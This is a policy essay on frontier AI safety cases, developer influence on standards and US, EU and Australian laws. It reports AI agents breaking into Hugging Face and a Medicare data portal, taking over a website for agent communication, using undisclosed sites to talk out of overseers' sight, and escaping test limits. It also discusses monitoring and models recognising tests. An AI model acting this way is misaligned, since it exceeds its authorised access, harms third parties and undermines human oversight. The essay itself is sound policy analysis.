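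Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, although a real developer would be surer of some than of others. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all eight hold is only about 66 per cent. A regulator might find that much too low, but would not see the figure unless the template required it. The top-level claim has no numerical limit either, because Goemans and colleagues thought one would suggest a rigour nobody had yet achieved. They accepted that the word "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

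The template covers attacks by people using AI but leaves attacks by AI systems acting on their own for later research, because such abilities were still speculative. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a security test. Authors with no product to sell can therefore also leave out a threat that turns out to matter, so a gap in a developer's draft is weak evidence of bad faith.

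### How developers come to write the standards

Developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who know how to run the tests. While safety cases are voluntary, developers also decide what a normal one looks like. A legislature that later defines good practice will probably look at what the leading companies already do. Some companies are also proposing standards directly to legislatures. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training, and its own training guidelines also include live monitoring.

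Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and plan to write standards together. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. SAFA would decide which models need assessment, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. If the plan goes ahead, the three companies will have founded the body that accredits their auditors.

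Under an immediate mandate, the government would still depend on developers. A regulator with a year to publish a template needs people who have tested frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or relied on one for access. The regulator would probably have to consult the same few companies in a hurry, while they lobbied hard because their releases were at stake. A mandate could at least guarantee it access to models and test records.

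Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases might be either more or less open to capture than detailed rules. Companies can lobby over the many numbers in detailed rules, but once those numbers are public, anyone can check whether a company meets them. A safety case has fewer fixed numbers, but its review may be a long and partly secret conversation between experts who used to be colleagues. Waiting longer to require safety cases by law would not remove either danger.

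### OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but they also recommend specific practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of them. Developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on their training tasks, and keep records of what their agents did in storage that nobody can alter. They should monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run.

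The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning. They exclude models' internal use and public release, although OpenAI described its safeguards for both in November. A legislator who copied the guidelines as a general template for safety cases would leave out most of what the public encounters.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that a company that fully followed the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice but would still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Above all, he wanted a rule that an attempt at misbehaviour counts as an incident even if somebody stops it. If monitors block nine attempts out of ten, a log of completed incidents records only a tenth of the misbehaviour, and better monitors would make the model look better behaved.

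He also wanted more people to be able to stop a run. The guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for OpenAI, and he would have added the board and members of the technical staff.

These guidelines don't seem designed to make OpenAI's work easier, since manual reviews, dissenting reports and paused runs all take time. The Indian Express also quotes OpenAI's invitation for outside feedback. But OpenAI chose who may approve a run, and a regulator that adopted that part of the guidelines would leave the decision with the developer.

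OpenAI's later proposal for measuring capability is more open to criticism. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards under which a company must show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels on other evaluations and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without moving it closer to the limit.

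OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time to help establish a common measure, but it calculated the values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator enforcing a limit based on these values would have to trust the company's own measurement. The admitted weaknesses suggest the proposal was made honestly, but they are also a reason not to write it into law yet.

### Anthropic's draft bill

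In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress an early, private draft of a federal law, one of several competing proposals. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and public reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. Baker Botts mentions no duty to write a safety case.

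The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The choice of thresholds and causes would decide a good many cases:

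| Near-term danger | Could the department ask a judge to block the model? |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage | Yes |
| A cyberattack causing $900 million in damage and 40 serious injuries | No, because it is below both thresholds |
| A biological weapon killing 60 people | Yes |
| A chemical weapon killing 1,000 people | No, unless it also involves one of the listed causes |

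California's SB 1047 set a threshold of $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it could have covered the second case. The gap for chemical weapons is harder to explain. Goemans and colleagues list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one area that a full safety case should cover. Anthropic may have had a good reason to include only the biological part, such as believing that AI adds little to the other dangers, but a legislator should ask what the reason was.

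High thresholds are defensible because stopping a company from selling its product is a drastic power, and officials can misuse it or misjudge the evidence. Anthropic has also been fairly consistent, since it asked for similar limits on enforcement under SB 1047. But the bill has three provisions that would each suit a large developer. It would put the burden of proof on the government, bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, and override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

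An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The spokesperson said the proposals had been public since June as part of the company's policy framework. Anthropic declined to comment on how widely it had pitched the bill.

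### The charge of moat digging

Critics often accuse companies that ask for regulation of wanting rules their rivals will struggle to meet. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, came close to making this accusation in mid-September, before reports of Anthropic's draft bill. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption from competition law want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such an exemption a few days earlier.

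Amodei had said he wanted only a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Neither reply addresses the barriers to entry. OpenAI answers that concern better when it argues that common standards would stop the more cautious companies from falling behind, because a company that fears being undercut by a careless rival has an honest reason to want the same rule for everyone.

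Anthropic's policy framework, on which the bill is based, would also exempt most newcomers. It covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Larger developers would still have an advantage. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion.

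Smaller companies worry more about who writes the rules than about cost. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write them. 李 reports a similar fear that developers of open models, which anyone can download, may find it hard to take part in setting SAFA's standards.

Ferguson had been less worried in August. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If he is right, the leading companies have not yet shut out their rivals, but they have a growing reason to try.

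### Telling distortion from influence

A developer influences a standard when its views change the text, and distorts it when its interests make the text worse for the public, either by making the rules too lenient for the developer or by making them needlessly hard for everyone else. A developer that knows more than anyone about a danger ought to have influence, so a law's resemblance to a company's existing practice is weak evidence that the company distorted the law.

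SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer's influence on a rule harms the public. Anthropic influenced the bill's enforcement rules, but Brookings and Anthropic disagreed about whether the change left the public worse off. The governor vetoed the bill, so the rules were never tested in practice and the disagreement was not resolved.

Better evidence of distortion would come from records that companies rarely publish. An investigator could compare successive drafts of a threshold with the company's test results to see whether the threshold rose just as its newest model approached it. Internal risk estimates might be higher than those the company gave the regulator. A list of rejected suggestions might show that the company dropped the expensive ones without giving a technical reason.

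An outsider could also compare a developer's template with one that independent experts wrote for the same danger. Suppose the two differ on ten points. If either template were equally likely to be the more lenient on each point, the developer's would be more lenient on at least eight only about 5 per cent of the time. This test is rough, because one honest belief, such as that current models are fairly safe, could explain several of the differences. A regulator could still use it to identify which choices to question.

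Ferguson and Gomez argued mostly from companies' motives. Those motives are a good reason to check a company's draft closely, but they don't prove that the draft is bad.

### What could limit the influence

Having public institutes write the templates removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Goemans and colleagues also point out that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer working alone could miss them. But an institute needs money and access to models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts within the industry about whether the American government's testing centre has enough expertise and funding to examine frontier systems. Companies have an interest in raising these doubts, but they may well be right. If so, a legislature that wants public templates will have to pay for them.

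Open consultation costs less, but its value depends on whether the drafter has to respond. OpenAI invited comments on its guidelines and got a useful one from thezvi about blocked attempts, but it can ignore him. A regulator could require the drafter of any template it adopts to publish the main objections and answer each one. Companies can afford to send far more comments than universities or charities, so the regulator should judge comments by their arguments, not their number. Anthropic's bill received less scrutiny because outsiders learned of the text through press reports. Its ideas had been public for months, but the exact numbers and the list of causes matter most in this case.

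Disclosure of authorship is the easiest safeguard and the weakest. It can alert readers to check a threshold that a company wrote, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is wrong. Goemans and colleagues list their employers, so readers can see that no developer wrote the template. They also thank 23 people for feedback without giving their affiliations, so readers have to look up each person to find out whether a company commented on a draft. A regulator could ask for that information, along with who paid for the work and who supplied the data.

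Independently written alternative templates would reveal more, since they show what a different author would have chosen. Some of the material exists, such as METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers not yet at the frontier. It starts with cheap preliminary tests, which would also help reduce compliance costs for smaller companies. However, it is a template for a company-wide safety framework, and a regulator would need a template for a safety case.

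Outsiders also need access to the model to test a rival template. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI gave four organisations some of this access in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are fairly good, although thezvi thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

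The field is so small that even independent templates may share blind spots. Buhl helped write both the cyber template and the previous month's general paper on safety cases, and later joined the AI Safety Institute, where four of her co-authors on the template already worked. A regulator could commission its counter-template from people with different training, such as the York safety engineers who criticised the AI literature, or security staff who defend power stations. It could then apply both templates to the same model and ask the developer to explain every point where the verdicts differ.

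## Whether voluntary practice turned into legal duties

A regulator can compare rival templates only if developers have to give it safety cases. By November 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI required a document called a safety case, but legislators had turned several other voluntary practices into legal duties. The voluntary-first path is based on the predictions that developers would improve the methods by using them and that the law would follow once the methods were ready. The record of those other practices gives some evidence on both predictions.

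### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

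By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements* counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Karnofsky had found only three relatively detailed ones in 2024, so the promise probably led companies to publish sooner. But on METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework ten months after the deadline.

In the text of California's frontier AI law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislators gave this as their reason for making reports compulsory. To that extent, law did follow voluntary practice, only two years after the first company tried a framework.

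### Few published safety cases

The number of frameworks says little about whether companies learned to write safety cases. Few have published an argument about a specific system.

Anthropic probably came closest in October 2025, with a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or oversight. The report set out claims and evidence that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed it and agreed about the level of risk, but disputed parts of the reasoning. Earlier that year, researchers at Google DeepMind had published tests of whether a model could get round its overseers, and explained how a model failing them could support the argument that it is unable to scheme.

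Both documents contain an argument based on evidence, as a safety case does, but each covers only one kind of danger. OpenAI lists safety cases among its internal processes, but outsiders cannot judge these safety cases unless OpenAI publishes them.

METR's review of Anthropic's report is the kind of exchange that Buhl and colleagues hoped for, but developers have published too few such arguments to show whether regular practice would improve the method. Testing improved in other ways. For instance, OpenAI began forecasting a model's misbehaviour before release and checking the forecasts afterwards. But testing also became harder as models got better at recognising it, so practice may have improved testing a good deal without fully offsetting the added difficulty.

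### Promises that changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The revision also introduced regular risk reports. The removal of the pledge fits Ryan Greenblatt's expectation that companies would not stop voluntarily.

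OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, when it said it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes fit poorly with the Seoul promise not to proceed when a company cannot keep a risk below its threshold. That promise made no exception for competition, but no government could enforce it.

Developers could also easily opt out of outside testing. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model. The commentary gives no reason, and there may have been a good one. Still, the institute depended on Anthropic's cooperation because it could not require a test.

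Some restraint was still voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. No law required this decision, which probably cost the company a great deal of money. Promises weakened that same year, so a company's written policy is only a rough guide to what it will do under pressure. Relying on such decisions is risky for the public because a rival with worse test results can still release its model.

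### What the laws demand

The laws and agreements since California's SB 1047 differ most in whether a developer has to explain why its remaining risk is acceptable.

| Measure | Does it bind? | What document does it demand? | Must the developer argue that risk is acceptable? | Who reviews it? | Who can block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act binds, but signing the Code is optional | A safety framework, and a Model Report for each model | Yes, under the Code | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |
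| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A framework, a report on each new model and summaries of risk assessments | No | Nobody has to judge the substance | Nobody under this law |
| California's SB 813 | It binds a state agency, not developers | None from developers | No | A designated organisation, if a developer hires one | Nobody |
| California's AB 1405 | It binds auditors, from 2029 | An audit report, where there is an audit | No | A registered auditor | Nobody |
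| New York's amended RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No | A state office | Nobody beforehand |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | No | An independent auditor | Nobody beforehand |
| White House accord | No | No safety case | No | An outside auditor | Only the company itself |
| Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 | Not yet | A published safety and security framework | Not settled | A proposed regulator and the country's AI Safety Institute | Not settled |

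#### Europe

The EU's requirement is the closest to a safety case. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Under the Code, a company must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. These are three of the things Buhl and colleagues wanted from a safety case.

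A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show some other way that it complies with the Act. A company can release a model before the Commission has accepted its report, but the Commission can then demand changes or withdraw the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026. Because companies need not publish their full reports, the public can see little of the most relevant test of whether developers can write adequate arguments.

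#### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds and reduce risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in the system cards they already publish.

Suppose a developer writes: "We tested whether the model could help build a biological weapon. It scored 40, below our threshold of 50, so we released it." This could satisfy SB 53's requirement for assessments and results. A reader would still not know why a score of 50 indicates danger or how often the test misses a dangerous model. The European Code requires developers to explain why the risk is acceptable, so this developer would have to explain at least the choice of threshold.

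The California law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This resembles a filing duty, except that the developer files a summary rather than a safety argument. The law gives the office no power to stop a model because of an alarming summary.

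SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. However, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a developer that hid a flaw to avoid a costly delay, the fine had to exceed $20 billion, or 20,000 times that maximum, to make disclosing the flaw cheaper than hiding it.

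SB 53 requires a developer to keep the promises in its current framework but does not specify what those promises must be. The developer can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully removed its pledge to pause even if the pledge had been in the framework that California requires.

#### New York and Illinois

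The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state settled on an amended act close to California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois then became the third state to adopt the same core template.

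Illinois added one major duty by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure towards independent verification, because the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write themselves. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

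A compliance audit can show that a developer ignored its own policy, but it may not show that the policy was too weak. For example, an Illinois auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests would detect the danger.

#### The accord and Australia's plan

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A government can use such an agreement to get several rivals to adopt the same practice quickly, but Anthropic's revised framework shows how a company can drop a promise when it becomes burdensome.

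Australia's plan would go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for companies: to keep models secure throughout development, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to new standards as the technology changes. The government has not published a draft law, defined a frontier AI company or a serious risk, or said whether the regulator could keep a model off the market.

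### Writing the duty first and starting it later

Legislators in California and Illinois knew that AI auditing was immature, and some responded by enacting duties that would start years later. This differs from both positions of 2024 because a delayed duty applies on a fixed date, whether or not the methods are ready.

The clearest case is AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. At one hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce applied the voluntary-first argument to auditors instead of developers. According to Citizen Portal, a website about local government, she called the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards or professional framework, and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to poor audits and breed distrust.

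The California Legislature passed the bill anyway, but the versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that it delayed the start from January 2027 to January 2029 and weakened a rule on conflicts of interest. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to its summary, the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit. The delay gives people time to write standards, but the weaker employment rule does not address immature methods and gives auditors more reason to please a future employer.

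SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for deciding which assessors are competent enough to be designated "independent verification organizations". The agency must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the law does not tie them to a test that may soon fail. The assessed company may pay the assessor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

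The bill was riskier at first. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Victims could have lost their right to compensation because of a certificate based on poor tests. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Critics of early mandates worry that officials will give weak evidence too much authority, and legislators removed the provision most likely to do that.

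CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that California considered including yearly outside audits in the law, starting in 2030, but dropped them. Illinois will require them from 1 January 2028. California must publish its criteria for assessors by the same day, but its register does not have to exist until a year later. The first companies that Illinois requires to buy an audit may therefore choose among firms that no state has checked.

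Whether this was a mistake depends on whether good auditors appear before 2028. Firms have a reason to train auditors now, because some of the world's richest companies will soon have to hire them. A purely voluntary scheme would give these firms less certainty of finding customers. But the duty will begin even if good auditors are not available, and developers may then buy the paperwork from whoever is.

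### OpenAI's change of position

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before its planned adjournment in December. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wanted common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. These would apply to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to small developers. OpenAI also wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to demonstrate that their safeguards work, which is the part of the proposal closest to a safety case.

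Lehane answered the call to wait much as Bengio and colleagues had in 2023. He wrote that no first step would be perfect, but that waiting too long was now the greater risk.

OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, so its September call for mandatory rules was a large step. The company had already moved in that direction earlier in the summer, when it published a blueprint asking the federal government to build a lasting framework on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 15 July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised those states for moving towards a common baseline. The September statement was more urgent and used the word "mandatory". It also endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, which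 the governor signed that day.

OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills. It said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". It pointed to its Astra model and to early evidence that AI agents could do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

Outsiders saw other reasons. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* described the announcement alongside a series of embarrassing incidents. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. Other agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents, and company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks after learning of it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer one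 national law to different laws in each state.

Stanciuc is sceptical for another reason. She remarks that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. But her summary probably makes OpenAI's request sound stricter than it was. She lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted, but Lehane doesn't include them in his outline of the federal law. He mentions such a test only as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra before wider use inside the company. A legislator who read the news report could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI had asked for an approval duty.

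OpenAI's motives matter less for the public than whether it keeps supporting binding rules when Congress proposes ones it dislikes. Lehane wrote that the company would back serious proposals even if they were not exactly what it would have designed, but nobody could test that promise until a bill with a realistic chance of passing reached a vote.

### Evaluations, incidents or capabilities

Better methods do not seem to have brought about any of these laws, although on the voluntary-first path they should. SB 53 lists its reasons, including the chance that advanced models might soon help with attacks or escape control, the recommendations of the governor's expert group, and gaps in what companies reported. It does not state that anyone had learned to measure these dangers reliably. SB 813 and AB 1405 suggest that no one had, because legislators would not need to spend years identifying competent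 assessors if the field already had them.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents explain some of the later measures but not the earlier ones. The Illinois bill had passed the legislature by 29 May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a week later, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The best-known incident of the year therefore could not have prompted the first state law to require independent audits. Lehane's July statement supporting the state laws also came out a day before Hugging Face announced the attack.

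The breach did expose a weakness in existing laws. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one from a stolen model and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company during a security test that hurt nobody might fit none of these.

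OpenAI later proposed a rule requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model got past the organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Lehane's statement does not name Hugging Face, but the proposed rule closely describes that kind of event. The breach may therefore have affected what OpenAI wanted in a law more than whether it wanted one.

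Legislators can also link a recent alarm to an older bill. When McNerney celebrated the signing of SB 813, he cited what the public had learned "just this week" about the dangers of AI agents. He had been working on the bill since at least March 2025, so the incidents did not prompt it, though they may have helped it win its final votes on 30 August.

#### The Medicare breach

Australia provides the strongest case that an incident prompted a law. In 2024, its government issued voluntary guardrails for AI and promised mandatory ones for high-risk systems. In December 2025, it abandoned that promise and chose to rely on existing laws, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains. Eleven months later, it announced binding duties for frontier developers.

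In between, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files in June, and that the proposal for a regulator stems from the investigation into the breach. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although he also said its direct effects were minor. The delay may have mattered as much as the breach, since rapid reporting is one of the six duties and an official review of the incident recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting deadlines.

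Even in this case, the breach was only part of the cause. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, told the broadcaster ABC that the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities. The government was already planning legislation on AI standards, and each of the six duties matches advice from a parliamentary committee. The breach probably brought the plan forward and made it stricter.

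The review also suggested that the government explore limits on how a regulator may use what companies disclose about incidents. Such limits would also encourage companies to be candid in safety cases. The government accepted the recommendation but has not said what the limits would be. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where qualified testers for these models would come from. Australia's government, like the legislatures of California and Illinois, has decided to require outside checks before it knows who will carry them out.

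#### Britain

Britain's experience gives little support to the idea that laws follow better evaluations. Its institute has tested frontier models before release for longer than almost any other public body, so it had some of the expertise that advocates of a voluntary-first path say a regulator needs. In July 2025, a minister told a member of Parliament who had asked about compulsory pre-release testing that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fourteen months later, the government had not even published a consultation.

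Even with a competent evaluator in place, the Hugging Face breach did not lead to a bill within a few months. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a parliamentarian asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused" and proposed putting the institute on a statutory footing.

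#### Capability gains

Growing AI capabilities are an explanation that fits more of the timeline. California's legislators cited them in 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and OpenAI cited them a year later. But nearly everyone who wants a law on frontier AI can cite them, including people who would have wanted one anyway. Capabilities also grew as quickly in Britain as in Illinois, so they may explain why so many governments took up the subject, but not which ones acted.

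Capabilities and incidents are also hard to separate. An AI agent that cannot hack is unlikely to break into a health portal, so a jump in ability makes such breaches more likely. Several of the incidents happened during tests. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing, the fourth such case. Evaluations influenced the debate in this sense, but people were alarmed because companies had failed to contain the models they were testing.

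### What this record can prove

No government required full safety cases in 2024, so nobody can compare the results of requiring them then with the results of waiting. If a regulator had demanded them, developers might have produced dozens of bad documents, or they might have learned faster because someone would have had to read and criticise their work. The few published examples don't show which outcome was more likely.

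The New York and Illinois laws largely followed California's template, so the three states' choice to require frameworks rather than safety cases is closer to one decision than to three. Companies encouraged the copying. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states should agree on a baseline that Congress can then adopt.

Voluntary practice was not entirely voluntary either. Companies signed the Seoul commitments at a government-organised summit, and several expected regulation. Some may have published frameworks to influence a future law or to avoid a stricter one. If so, they were partly responding to the prospect of a law, and they might have done less if legislators had convincingly promised to wait.

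*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and faces a similar problem. The voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable systems but also have the weakest institutions, so Rost cannot tell whether oversight fails because the systems are hard to understand or because the companies designed the arrangements to be weak. Rost concludes that six cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish a cause. The same caution applies to comparing Australia and Britain. Australia acted after an agent entered one of its government's websites, and Britain had not acted by September, but the countries also differ in their politics, their AI industries and how far they had already gone with legislation.

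From 2028, Illinois will have yearly audits, while California will have similar duties without them. This will not be much of a natural experiment, because the same few companies sell the same models in both states. If the audits make those models safer, Californians will benefit too, and a comparison between the states will find no difference.
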